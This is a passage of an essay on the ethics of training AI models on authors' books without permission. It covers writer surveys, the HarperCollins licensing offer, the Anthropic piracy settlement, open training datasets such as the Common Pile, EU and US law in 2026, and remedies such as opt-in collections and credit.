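Authors don't mind that a web browser copies each page it displays, so not every copy matters morally. A student's photocopy of a book matters mainly because it replaces a purchase. An author can therefore claim the price of a book from a company that took it from a pirate site, but has a much weaker claim against a company that bought the book and scanned it. But if the finished model can reproduce the author's novel for anyone who asks, the developer has kept something much more like the photocopy.

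Ownership of the result also separates the two kinds of learning. A writer cannot sell her ear for dialogue or run a thousand copies of it, and other writers can learn from her books. A company owns its model and rents it out. According to Stanford Law School's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's 'The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use'*, most AI tools come with terms that forbid people to train new models on their output. A developer that defends its own training as learning, and then forbids rivals to learn from its model, claims a freedom it denies to others. But it could remove the inconsistency by dropping the ban, which would do nothing for the novelist whose work it trained on. Giving the model away would likewise remove the difference in ownership, and with it Borghi's worry about who owns the result, but nobody would have asked the novelist for permission.

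Brauneis adds that human learners, unlike models, are also an audience. People put stories, songs and photographs online for free because they hope to persuade somebody, win fans, sell tickets or be liked, all of which require a human audience. A young writer who loves a free story may buy the author's next book or tell her friends about it, which a model will never do. This helps explain why an author might welcome a million readers, even if they pay nothing, and still resent one crawler.

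### Whether the developer is a person learning with a tool

All of this compares a person with a machine, and developers can object that the comparison is unfair. EFF argues that you shouldn't need permission to read a web page, whether you read it "with your own eyes, or use software to help". A blind reader whose software copies the text and turns it into speech needs no more permission than a sighted reader. Brauneis, who opposes EFF on licensing, agrees that the comparison is really between humans who learn without computers and humans who learn how to automate a process.

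That description shows why the objection is only partly right. The blind reader's software helps him understand the book. After a training run, nobody at the company writes better thrillers or knows Bartz's novel any better, though the engineers have learned how to build a machine that writes. They are exercising a real freedom to make and sell things, but governments routinely tax that freedom and attach conditions to it in ways that would be wrong if applied to thinking. So McIntyre's contrast still holds when we replace the model with the people behind it, because freedom of thought protects the young writer but mostly does not protect the manufacturer.

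A graduate student might train a small model on Moshfegh's novels to find out what makes her prose recognisable. The student would be using the same technique as a company that sells imitation Moshfegh, but for study. Whether this is acceptable seems to depend more on the student's purpose than on whether a computer did the learning.

### What each difference would justify

The differences support different remedies, and few of them support a right to refuse.

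| Difference | How well it holds | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Only people have freedom of thought | Well | Nothing by itself, since creators need a right over learning first |
| Owners may bar copying tools | Well | A right to refuse, for whoever controls the website |
| People answer for their influences | Fails, because developers are people | Credit and disclosure |
| Scale | Well | Payment or public support for creators as a group |
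| Exact copying | Partly | The price of a copy, and a right to refuse if the model can reproduce the work |
| Private ownership of the model | Only for closed models | A share of the profits, or an open model |

Someone who thinks copyright exists only to encourage new work could also reject payments to creators. According to an argument of this kind in Lawfare, creators did help AI companies build their models, but copyright routinely lets people profit from others' work in ways that seem unfair, because its purpose is to encourage new ideas. That may be right about copyright, but it does not settle what a developer owes morally. A government could also pay creators through a levy without claiming that anyone had infringed their rights.

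A right to refuse looks most defensible if it is much narrower than McIntyre's. Creators might have no claim over learning in general, only a claim against anyone who turns their whole body of work into a source of substitutes for it. Freedom of thought would then explain why a human imitator may go ahead and a developer may not. The problem of the leftover debt would also shrink, because we expect a writer who builds a career on somebody else's style to acknowledge it. Even this narrow claim is uncertain, because it rests on the same comparison with adaptation that made the consent view plausible, and a critic could say that Moshfegh no more owns her style than Hemingway owned short sentences.

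If they do have it, a compulsory licence like the one in case C could fairly cover general training, where one novel is a tiny share of trillions of words, but not tuning a model to write like a particular living author. Moshfegh could refuse to allow such tuning of a model on her style, even at a good price.

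## What creators object to when they are asked or paid

Research can show whether writers still object after being paid, but whether they are right to object is a matter for argument. The best evidence would come from writers whom a developer had paid in full without asking permission, as in case B, but hardly any exist. Most of the evidence comes from writers who were neither asked nor paid, and from interviews in which people imagined being asked, paid or both. Authors have also had two real sums of money to react to: an offer made through HarperCollins in 2024 and the settlement with Anthropic that a judge approved in July 2026.

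### Surveys that combine pay with permission

In late 2023, a few months after The Atlantic reported that developers were training AI on the pirated books in Books3, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, surveyed 2,400 of its members. It found "nearly universal opposition" to training without permission, according to *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025).

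Later surveys had similar results. *Aotearoa's writers and publishers are concerned about works being used* reports the responses of 120 writers and publishers to a survey by CLNZ, New Zealand's copyright licensing body, between November 2024 and January 2025. About 71 per cent were concerned that developers might train on their work. Of those who knew that a developer already had, 73 per cent had not consented. CLNZ has an interest in finding demand for licences, but nothing suggests that it fabricated that demand.

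In a British survey for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, Collett (2025) questioned 258 published novelists and 74 people in the book trade, such as editors and agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 59 per cent of the novelists said they knew that developers had trained on their work "without permission or payment", 39 per cent said that AI had already reduced their income, and 85 per cent expected it to do so. The Independent reports that 86 per cent favoured opt-in.

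A creator who objects to AI training "without permission or payment" may object to the lack of permission, the lack of payment, or both. The Bookseller reports that Collett thinks it only fair for writers to be both asked and paid. Most writers seem to agree, but that leaves open whether they would object to being paid without being asked.

Collett also found that nearly half of respondents favoured collective licensing run by an industry body, which might mean that the body, not the novelist, decides who may train on her book. This suggests that many writers would let a negotiator give permission for them. Delegating permission doesn't show that they value it only as a way to get a better price, since people also let trusted relatives make medical decisions for them.

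*Precarity and Solidarity* reports a May 2024 survey of 137 professional fiction writers. The queer and disabled writers whose comments the researchers analysed thought generative AI was unethical because developers had used copyrighted work without authorisation. Among the 54 respondents who were both queer and disabled, 72 per cent called its effects very negative, compared with 52 per cent of the others. The overall results therefore depend heavily on who responded. Recruitment began with one researcher's own contacts, and 62 per cent of the sample were disabled, compared with 11 per cent in an Authors Guild survey.

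### Thirty-three writers on what would make them agree

Gero and colleagues interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada for about an hour each. They sought a varied group, which included novelists, poets, journalists and fan fiction writers. Eleven of the 33 earned most of their income from creative writing, and eight regularly used language models in some part of their work.

The interviewers described situations much like the five cases. In one, a company has trained on several of the writer's books and charges a monthly subscription for the model. The interviewers could then change a detail, such as making the developer a university doing research or a non-profit offering the model free to everyone. They also asked which conditions would persuade the writer to agree, such as a single fee, royalties, credit, or a ban on uses that compete with her books.

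The writers expected others to learn from them and even imitate them, and several thought that helping others do so was part of being a writer. But they saw training as different. One romance novelist compared it to selling foreign rights, which a writer does by contract. This resembles the comparison with translation that makes the consent view plausible, and it suggests that at least some writers are not claiming the broad right over learning that McIntyre considered and came to doubt.

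Professional writers wanted pay above all, but many of them described it as a form of respect. One remarked that NASA would have to pay well for a novelist's expertise if it needed any. This complicates the payment test, in which the fee counts as compensation for a loss. If a writer takes the fee as recognition, it might also end a complaint about disrespect, and that complaint would then look economic when it was not.

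It also explains why a very small fee can be worse than none. A journalist estimated that a fair share for one contribution among so many might be 23 cents, and did not want a cheque for it. Another writer, who works with language models, doubted that the companies owed any single author much and preferred a tax or grant to offset the disruption the companies cause. That fits the economic view well, although the money would go to writers as a group.

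Payment would not resolve a few of the objections. A fantasy novelist who hoped to keep improving did not want a model to learn from the early books. An essayist who had written throughout a gender transition was happy for people to read the old pieces online, where they could see the date of each one. A model would strip out that context, and the essayist feared that someone could then use the writing against other trans people. Both objections concern particular works, so a writer who could choose which ones to hand over would have much less reason to object. French and German law already give authors a right to withdraw published work, according to *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*.

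Other writers were pleased to contribute. One professional novelist, who had never used a language model, thought that influencing how such a machine thinks would probably secure a place in history more surely than an encyclopedia entry. Two writers from racial groups that models represent poorly wanted to add their work for that reason. A Black writer and scholar, however, worried that models would blend everyone's work into an art without race, which would mostly benefit white people in power. A single rule for all of them, whether a ban on training or compulsory licensing, would override at least one writer's considered wishes.

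Gero and colleagues conclude that most of the 33 writers did not object to training in principle, and worried more about the power of the companies than about the technology. Many would have helped train a model that taught people to read, but did not believe anyone could hold a developer to that purpose. The fantasy novelist would have considered agreeing if nobody could use the model to write rival novels, but expected users to lie about what they were writing. When the interviewers asked who would look after their interests, some writers named their agents, but most trusted only other writers.

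This distrust matters for cases D and E, which assume that the novelist knows what she is agreeing to and that the developer keeps its word. Someone who refuses because she expects the developer to break the agreement may not object to the use it describes. Better contracts, or a model that writers ran themselves, could address her concern. A higher fee could partly address it by compensating her for the risk, but it would not give her the say she wanted in how the model was used.

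These interviews are useful for learning writers' reasons, but the researchers chose the 33 participants for their differences, so nobody can infer from them what share of writers would accept a fee. The writers were also answering mostly hypothetical questions, at a time when few of them thought language models wrote well enough to compete. By 2025, 51 per cent of the novelists in Collett's study thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and that fear may make people refuse uses they would otherwise have allowed.

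### Paid work and personal projects

The clearest sign that payment alone does not satisfy creators comes from a smaller set of interviews, in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, with seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers. All 20 wanted payment if developers trained on their work, and almost all wanted developers to ask first. The few who didn't think developers needed to ask were employees who thought their work belonged to the company.

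People distinguished sharply between what they made for an employer and what they made for themselves. One product designer felt detached from designs that existed only to serve sellers and customers, and did not mind a model learning from them. Another felt the same about his work for an employer, but said he would be "mad" if anyone used his personal projects. The researchers conclude that compensation may not be enough for such projects. Radin's distinction between the jeweller's ring and the widow's describes the same difference, which here appears within one person's work.

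The second designer's reason was that he did not want others to profit from something he cared about, so perhaps a free model would have bothered him less. One creative writer in the group said that once somebody had paid her for the rights, the work was theirs and she did not much mind if they trained on it. But she worried about what a model that could really write novels would do to an industry that was already hard to make a living in.

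Credit was less popular than pay. Some participants wanted it, while others thought nobody would recognise their names or feared blame for what a model produced. One participant would have been furious to find that a far-right group had made images with a model trained on his work. Naming him as a contributor would have made that worse, so a developer that credits everyone as a courtesy could wrong some contributors.

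The employees' answers also show why agreement can be weak evidence of contentment. A software engineer said that his company owned its staff and could do what it liked with their code, so there was no point in refusing. He would count as willing in a survey that recorded only whether people consented. The study cannot show how common such attitudes are, because it had only 20 participants, their average age was below 29, and many came from the researchers' networks. Many also had little experience of selling work under their own names.

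### HarperCollins and the billion-dollar price

In November 2024, HarperCollins made non-fiction authors an opt-in offer that was close to case D, except that the publisher had done the negotiating. According to Publishers Weekly, a company would pay $5,000 a title for three years, half of it to the author. The company agreed to limit word-for-word output and avoid training on pirated copies. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the company was Microsoft.

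The literary agent Robert Gottlieb said that most of his authors were uneasy, partly because they did not know who the buyer was. He also wondered what would happen when the three years ended, since it is hard to make a model forget a book, and whether $2,500 was enough for a deal with so many unknowns. The first two doubts are about whether an author could give valid consent, and only the last is about the price. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, was more positive. She liked that the publisher had asked, which acknowledged that the right to license belonged to authors, and she noted that someone with ten titles could earn real money.

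The best-known refusal came from Daniel Kibblesmith, who wrote the 2017 picture book *Santa's Husband*. He posted the offer online with the comment "Abominable." Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company* (2024) quotes him saying he would "probably do it for a billion dollars", or for enough money never to work again, "since that's the ultimate goal of this technology."

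He was joking about the billion, but he gave a serious economic reason for it. He based the figure on the loss of his profession, not on one picture book's share of a model, which is a sensible way to calculate full payment on the economic view. He may therefore have objected to more than the amount.

The consent view can also accept that Kibblesmith had a price. Many people would sell their house for enough money, but a buyer who moved in before they agreed would still wrong them. A counterexample to the view would be an author who was paid his full price without being asked and had no complaint left. Kibblesmith was in nearly the opposite position, since he was asked and refused, and this offer went no further. If anything wronged him, it was the offer itself, since $2,500 could easily seem insulting to a writer who expects the technology to end his career.

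### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

The Anthropic settlement is closer to case B, because Anthropic paid after it had taken the books. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the $1.5 billion covers more than 482,000 books, or about $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the titles by the time Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal and said it gave them "meaningful relief".

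But the settlement paid for pirated copies, not for training, which the court had held to be lawful. An author whose book Anthropic had only bought and scanned therefore received nothing. Even an author who was paid could reasonably think she had still not been paid for the use she minded most.

Some authors and publishers objected to Anthropic's settlement. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected arguments that it was too small, and TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) adds a complaint that the lawyers would earn too much. These objections are about money, but they may not support the economic view, because a judge reviewing a settlement mainly decides whether its terms are fair, which gives objectors good reason to talk about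 the terms. Someone who thought no sum could put the matter right would have had little to ask the judge for.

The high rate of claims doesn't show that authors were satisfied either. Once the settlement existed, refusing the $3,000 would not have removed anyone's book from Anthropic's library, and an author could take the money and still be angry. The unclaimed 9 per cent, about 43,000 books, isn't a measure of protest, since many of those authors may have died or never heard about the money.

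It is also doubtful that Anthropic's settlement was full payment, even by the market's standard. HarperCollins had a buyer willing to pay $5,000 a book for three years of use. Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book for books it had already taken. The comparison is rough, because the first sum bought permission for training and the second settled a piracy claim. Still, an author who complained after the settlement might simply have noticed that asking first would have cost Anthropic more.

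### Notices that refuse training

*Don't train your model on my novel* measures how often novels carry notices refusing AI training. In the winter of 2024–25, researchers checked bestsellers and new releases in 15 genres on Amazon's Canadian site. They found notices in 29 of 187 recent bestsellers (15 per cent) and 13 of 77 new releases (17 per cent). Queer romance and erotica had the highest rates, at nearly a quarter, but the numbers were too small to show a real difference between genres.

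The notices about AI in books differ in what they forbid. One in a self-published romance forbids any use of the book in AI models "for any purpose", and adds that the writer supports human creativity. The notice in Dav Pilkey's *Dog Man: Big Jim Begins* forbids training without written permission from the publisher, Scholastic, so a deal is still possible. Another cites the European opt-out, although the book was published in Britain, where that rule no longer applies.

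Only the notices in self-published books are good evidence of what an author thinks, because in other books the publisher usually supplies the wording and prints it in all its books. Gizmodo reports, for example, that Penguin Random House has added a notice to its copyright pages. A publisher that forbids training without its permission may be protecting authors or something it hopes to sell. About five books in six had no notice, but the lack of one doesn't mean the author has agreed to anything.

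### Whether a refusal is a bargaining position

People who want a better price have a reason to say that no price would be enough. A man who tells a developer that his family home is not for sale may accept the third offer, though he may have been sincere when he refused the first. Similarly, some writers who call training an outrage will license their work if they are offered more money, and many of the complaints in these surveys may be partly attempts to get a better offer. Other writers will accept a fee because refusing gains them nothing, and will feel as badly treated as before.

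Even if no amount of money would overcome creators' objections, that would not prove that training wrongs anybody. A whole street may hate a neighbour's purple door without having any claim over its colour. Creators' attitudes are evidence of a wrong only if something connects the two. The limits of the permission people give by publishing may depend on what they and their readers understand publishing to allow, or a custom of asking first could create a duty to ask. Surveys can help with both possibilities. The evidence slightly favours creators on the first, because the writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed accepted imitation by other people but still thought that training was a different kind of use.

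### An experiment on the five cases

A survey experiment could separate objections about pay from objections about permission, which existing surveys mix together. Researchers would first ask each writer for the lowest fee at which she would let a company train on one of her books. A few weeks later they would give her one short story about that book, chosen at random from seven versions. Five would be cases A to E, and the payment in B, C and D would match the fee she had named, to avoid the objection that it was simply too low. Writers who had said no fee would be enough would form a separate group, and their stories would use the going rate.

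The sixth version, in which a company asks, the writer agrees, and no money changes hands, is needed because case E differs from case D in two ways, the missing fee and the university. Each comparison would then change only one thing, or nearly so.

| Versions to compare | What changes | What a difference in complaints would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Full payment afterwards | Part of the complaint is about money |
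| B and D | The request and her agreement | Part of it outlasts full payment |
| C and D | The power to refuse | Writers mind even a lawful, paid use that they cannot stop |
| D and the unpaid company | The fee | Pay matters even to writers who have agreed |
| E and the unpaid company | Who runs the model, and why | Writers care what they are contributing to |

In the seventh version, a scholar counts the apologies in the writer's novels without asking permission, which hardly anyone thinks is needed. If writers resented the scholar as much as the company in case A, their answers would reflect a general dislike of surprises and would be poor evidence that training in particular needs consent.

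Afterwards, researchers should ask separately whether the developer treated the writer wrongly and whether she was worse off. They could then ask whether it still owed her more money, an apology, or removal of the book. Since pay can also express respect, they should ask what she took the payment to mean. Half the writers could read about a stranger's book, which would reduce the temptation to bargain, although they might still be loyal to their profession.

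Such a study would need more people than most of the surveys so far. If 60 per cent of writers complained in one version and 45 per cent in another, researchers would need about 175 people per version, or roughly 1,200 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Collett's 258 novelists would give fewer than 40 per version. The Authors Guild reached twice the required number in 2023, so recruitment should be possible, though members of a campaigning organisation may not answer as other writers would.

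Stated prices are unreliable, so researchers could also test case D with real work. Each writer would name the lowest price at which she would license an unpublished page for training a small model, and a computer would then draw a price at random. If the drawn price was at least as high as hers, she would license the page at the drawn price. Otherwise she would keep it. Overstating her minimum could only lose her a deal she wanted, so she would have no reason to do it. Cases A and B would have to stay hypothetical, because making them real would require taking somebody's writing without asking.

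## Whether such a wrong should limit what AI developers do

Even if training on creators' work without asking wrongs them in a way that money does not settle, it is unclear what developers should do about it. People sometimes wrong one another for good reasons, and the right response to a wrong can range from apologizing to giving up a project.

### How strongly a wrong can count

Some wrongs rule out an act no matter how much good it would do. A surgeon may not take one of a sleeping patient's kidneys, even if a stranger will die without it. Other wrongs are reasons against an act that a large enough benefit can outweigh. If you have promised to help a friend move house and you find an injured cyclist on the way, you should drive the cyclist to hospital. You still owe your friend an explanation, and probably help on another day, even though you did the right thing.

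An illustrator who says that training wronged her may only want an apology and her pictures kept out of the next model. The usefulness of image generators is no reason to refuse her that, though it can seem to answer her complaint if people assume she wants the generators abolished.

A benefit outweighs a wrong only if it is the right kind of benefit and there was no reasonable way to get it without the wrong. Your friend could fairly complain if you had left him alone with the piano for better-paid work. If an ambulance had already reached the cyclist, you should have driven on. The developer in case A can point to its profits but also to the students and patients who will use its model. Whether it could have helped them without taking the novel depends on what other text it could have used.

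On the economic view, the wrong leaves a debt that the developer can settle by paying. A developer that cannot pay may still have to abandon its project, just as a restaurant that cannot pay its waiters has to close, however good its food is. But once a novelist has been paid, nobody who holds this view can object to training on her work.

The consent view doesn't seem to support a bar on all training without permission, because how firmly a person's refusal protects a thing depends on what the thing is. Nobody may take a person's kidney without consent, but the state may buy a house against its owner's will to build a railway, and a hiker caught in a blizzard may burn a stranger's chairs to keep warm. A published novel is more like the house and the chairs, because training leaves it intact and its author has already offered it to strangers. So for ordinary training, the lack of permission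 seems to be a serious objection that a great public benefit could outweigh, though the developer would still owe the author something afterwards. The case for a bar is stronger when a developer uses an unpublished draft, or tunes a model on one living author's books so that it writes like her. It is hard to think of a public benefit that depends on imitating that writer in particular.

It also matters who weighs the benefits against the wrong. The hiker decides alone because he is freezing and there is nobody to ask. A company judges its own case when it decides that its product is valuable enough to justify taking other people's work, and it usually has plenty of time to ask. A parliament that passes a compulsory licence can also get the balance wrong, but it doesn't have the company's financial interest in selling the model.

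The speech view places its firmest limits on what a model produces. A developer can easily stop a chatbot from signing the novelist's name to stories she did not write, and hardly any benefit would be lost, so in practice the wrong is enough to rule this out. Training alone wrongs her only if people also have a duty to treat her book as speech, and that duty is probably too weak to stop anyone from building a useful general model.

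The commodification view is the hardest to turn into a limit on developers. Forbidding the licence in case D would override the novelist's own decision, and an apology would go to someone who was pleased with the deal. The view still gives publishers and legislators a reason to worry about where the industry is heading. In case A, the complaint that the developer treated five years of her work as bulk material supports a clearer obligation to her, and admitting the fault would do more to meet it than a cheque would.

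### One novel among ten trillion words

A developer could reply that any one author's complaint is slight because her share of the training text is so small. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a small model trained on two trillion tokens. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 15 million of that text. If GPT-4 trained on ten trillion words, as Brauneis reports, the novel's share was one part in 100 million. Even if the developer had trained on the novel ten times and everything else once, its share would have been only one part in ten million.

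These figures badly weaken a claim to money based on contribution. If a developer set aside $1 billion and divided it among writers by length, the novelist would get $10. The company behind the HarperCollins offer was willing to pay $5,000 a title, which suggests that a book is worth far more to a developer than its length implies, or that the company was also paying for legal safety. The figures don't weaken a claim for lost sales in the same way, because that claim depends on how the finished model affects her market. Like Gans's plan, though, it has little to do with how much her own book contributed.

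The complaint about permission does not depend on how much the book changed the model either. If an election clerk throws away one person's ballot, the voter has a complaint even though the result is almost certainly the same. The developer would have a better defense if training were like a tourist photographing a street and catching your house in the corner of the picture, which nobody thinks requires your permission. But the developer copied the whole novel and trained on every sentence, even though the effect on the model was tiny, whereas the tourist recorded only a glimpse of the house.

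Objections about effects are weaker when a creator's contribution is small. Suppose a novelist hates the thought of helping to build a dangerous machine, but has contributed only one part in 100 million to it. She can still object on principle, but her objection is weaker than if the machine depended on her book.

Each novel's small share of the training data also counts against the developer, because leaving one out barely affects the model. Suppose the nearly 10,000 writers who put their names to *Don't Steal This Book* had each published ten novels and refused to let anyone train on them. That would remove ten billion words, a thousandth of the ten trillion in the training data. The loss to the model would be somewhat larger than that share suggests, since Anthropic wanted books for the quality of their prose. A developer can consistently say that it needs many books but no particular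 one, just as a blood bank needs many donors but no particular one. In both cases, the need is a reason to make contributing easy, but it does not justify taking from people who have refused.

### Whether developers could do without

Developers can honour refusals far more easily than they can ask everybody for permission. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that developers cannot feasibly identify the owners of all the works they train on. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* calls the task daunting for the richest companies and impossible for smaller ones. A rough calculation supports EFF's worry that licensing would shut small developers out. At $5,000 for a book of 100,000 words, ten trillion words would cost $500 billion. Most web pages would cost far less per word, but the total would have to fall very far before a small company could pay it.

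The U.S. Department of Justice made a related argument in September 2026, in a filing that supported OpenAI in a copyright case. According to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), the department's lawyers told the judge that requiring paid licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. This is a weak excuse for a company, because a clothing firm cannot justify using child labour by pointing to rivals abroad. It is a better argument about what a licensing rule would achieve, since a novelist gains little from an American rule if a developer elsewhere trains on her book and sells the model to her readers.

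The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* raises a different worry about licensing, that Europe could end up renting AI systems from foreign multinationals without having settled creators' consent or their share of the revenue. This is a good reason not to expect too much from licensing, but it does not show that developers may use creators' work without asking. A rule that leaves some creators badly off can still protect those who want to refuse.

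The burden of asking everyone would matter most if developers needed everyone's text. OpenAI has claimed that they do, according to the headline of OSnews' *Impossible to create AI tools like ChatGPT without copyrighted material, OpenAI says*. The team that built the Common Pile tested a similar claim. They gathered 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone reuse it, and trained two models with 7 billion weights each. These performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with a similar computing budget.

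So developers can build a capable language model without taking anyone's novel, but it is less clear that they can build the best models that way. Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, and developers have released far stronger models since. At about four bytes per token, 8 terabytes of text is around two trillion tokens, less than a sixth of what GPT-4 reportedly trained on. A developer could train on the same text repeatedly, but the model would learn less each time.

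Open text also differs in kind from what developers usually collect. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes another large open collection, including about two million books from the Internet Archive. Much of its cultural material dates from the nineteenth century or earlier. *Common Corpus* suggests this could give models a more varied and creative style, but a model that got its fiction mainly from such books would learn little about how people talk now.

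Languages other than English have much less open text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest collection of openly licensed German text so far, with 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is about a thirteenth of my estimate for the Common Pile. A rule that limited developers to open text would therefore disadvantage German speakers more than English speakers, and speakers of smaller languages even more.

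An open licence does not remove every doubt about consent, either. Someone who put a story online in 2015 for anyone to reuse gave much broader permission than a novelist who published a book. But CC-BY-SA, one of the licences that Gienapp accepts, requires anyone who reuses a work to credit its author, and a chatbot trained on the story will not mention the story's author.

The benefit of training without permission is the difference between the model a developer builds that way and the one it could build with permission. If the permitted model would reach the same ability two years later, the benefit is having that ability two years sooner, not everything that AI does for people. Novels probably help a model write fiction far more than they help it check tax returns, but in fiction the main result is the competition that novelists fear. Books may also improve a model's general command of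 language, which helps with everything. Researchers could measure these gains by training matched models with and without recent novels and testing them on both kinds of task.

### The law in late 2026

As of early November 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States clearly required developers to ask or pay authors before training on lawfully obtained books. On 3 November, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that the exception for text and data mining generally covers the training of language models. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar does not count pirate sites as lawful sources and considers a robots.txt file enough for rightsholders to opt out.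 Separately, the EU's AI Act requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. American courts had not settled the question by 5 November (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search tool with material derived from a rival's summaries of cases. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, but the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

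### What developers could do

Developers could do more than the law requires. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) states that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of the implications of AI. Five options are relevant to the novelist's complaint.

| Option | Cases it avoids | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collections built by opt-in | A, B and C | Less text, and the work of asking |
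| Licences limited by purpose | A, B and C | Policing what people do with the model |
| Honouring refusals | A and B, for those who refuse, and C if the scheme lets them | A register, and a way to find copies |
| Limits on imitating named living artists | None, but it removes the use they have most reason to mind | Disappointed users and hard borderline cases |
| Credit | None, but it pays part of the debt in A, B and C | Little money, though some creators don't want it |

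An opt-in collection needs to leave people free to give their work away, as the novelist does in case E. If the law made every developer pay a fee that she could not waive, she could not make that gift. Szpunar addressed a similar point in a second opinion, on a Belgian law that gives authors and performers a right to payment from online services. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he accepted such a right in principle but said its holders must still be able to permit a use for free.

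### FicSim, a collection built by asking

*FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a small-scale example of opt-in. The researchers wanted to test embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare it with other texts. They needed long stories that the models had probably not been trained on, and chose fan fiction, stories that fans write about characters from existing books, films and games. They took the stories from Archive of Our Own, a site that has more than 15 million works and blocked a major web crawler in 2022. The site already allowed academics to collect information about its stories, but the researchers also asked each author for permission.

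The site has no private messages, so the researchers left a public comment under each story they wanted. The comment directed authors to a post with seven promises, including that the researchers would not criticise the stories or train on them, and would remove any story at any time for any reason. Authors who agreed signed a form, and anyone who wants the dataset must accept the ban on training. The collection has 90 stories, ranging from 10,001 to 488,772 words.

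Then the site suspended the researchers' account for spam. They had posted the same message to every author, following their university's ethics procedure, and a member of the site's support staff had told them that comments were a suitable way to ask. Their appeal failed. After the suspension, they decided not to approach anyone else because they did not want to worsen relations between fan writers and machine-learning researchers.

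Ninety stories were enough to show that the embedding models were much better at recognising a story's author than at comparing plots or themes, so literary scholars should be wary of relying on them. But nobody could train a large model on so few stories. Even if every story had been as long as the longest, the collection would have held 44 million words, about 1/230,000 of what GPT-4 was reportedly trained on.

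Johnson and colleagues do not report how many authors refused or never answered, so the refusal rate is unknown. The project ended because it lacked a proper channel for asking authors. A publisher or website that already writes to its authors could ask them all the same question in one message, as HarperCollins did, though it offered much more money. This would reach most living novelists whose books are in print, but not the owners of every web page.

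The researchers can keep their promise to remove a story at any time because the dataset is a set of files. They label each version so that others can tell which stories a result depended on. Removing a novel from a trained model is harder. The researchers also relied on other companies to keep part of their promise. For instance, they could send the stories to Claude for summaries because Anthropic did not train on text sent that way at the time.

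### Limits on use, refusals and credit

Writers who told Gero and colleagues that they would help to teach people to read, but did not trust developers to stop there, might accept a licence limited by purpose. The FicSim licence is limited in this way, but it depends on people who download the stories keeping their word. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. The university group in case E cannot, because it gives the model away, and anyone who downloads the weights can train them further for another purpose. Many writers would like this group's project best, but the group is the least able to promise them that nobody will use its model to write rival novels.

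A system for refusing AI training needs to cover every copy of a work. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared robots.txt signal against training, but a novelist cannot put such a file on a pirate site or in a printed book. She would need a register of works, and developers would need to search their collections for matching text. This should be practical, since Gienapp's software already removes duplicate documents from the German collection, and a developer could use similar matching to find copies of a novel whose author has refused. If an author refuses after a model has been trained, the company could exclude her work from its next model.

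A power to refuse does little for people who would lose too much by using it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar's opinion on these grounds, noting that no competition authority has found that press publishers can really bargain with Google. Newspapers rely on its search engine for readers. A novelist depends much less on any AI developer, so she could register her refusal without losing much.

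Limits on imitation would apply even to a model whose training nobody objects to. Developers could decline requests for a story in a named living writer's style, and refuse to tune a model on her books without her agreement. The limit on tuning would be easier to enforce, because somebody has to supply the books, whereas a user can describe a writer's style without naming her. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, points out that the Justice Department wanted courts to judge training separately from any infringing output, so even supporters of free training may accept some limits on output. Limits on imitation would go beyond copyright law, and they would need exceptions for parody and for students studying a writer's technique.

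Credit is the least burdensome remedy for a developer. It could publish a searchable list of the books it trained on, which is more than the summary that EU law requires, and let authors remove their names. An author who does not know that a company used her book cannot refuse the next use or ask for an apology. For a model that already exists, a list and an admission may be the most that a developer can reasonably offer her besides money. Destroying a general model because one novel made up a hundred-millionth of its training data would be disproportionate. Destruction might be the right remedy for a model tuned on one writer's books to imitate her, because little would be lost except its ability to do so.
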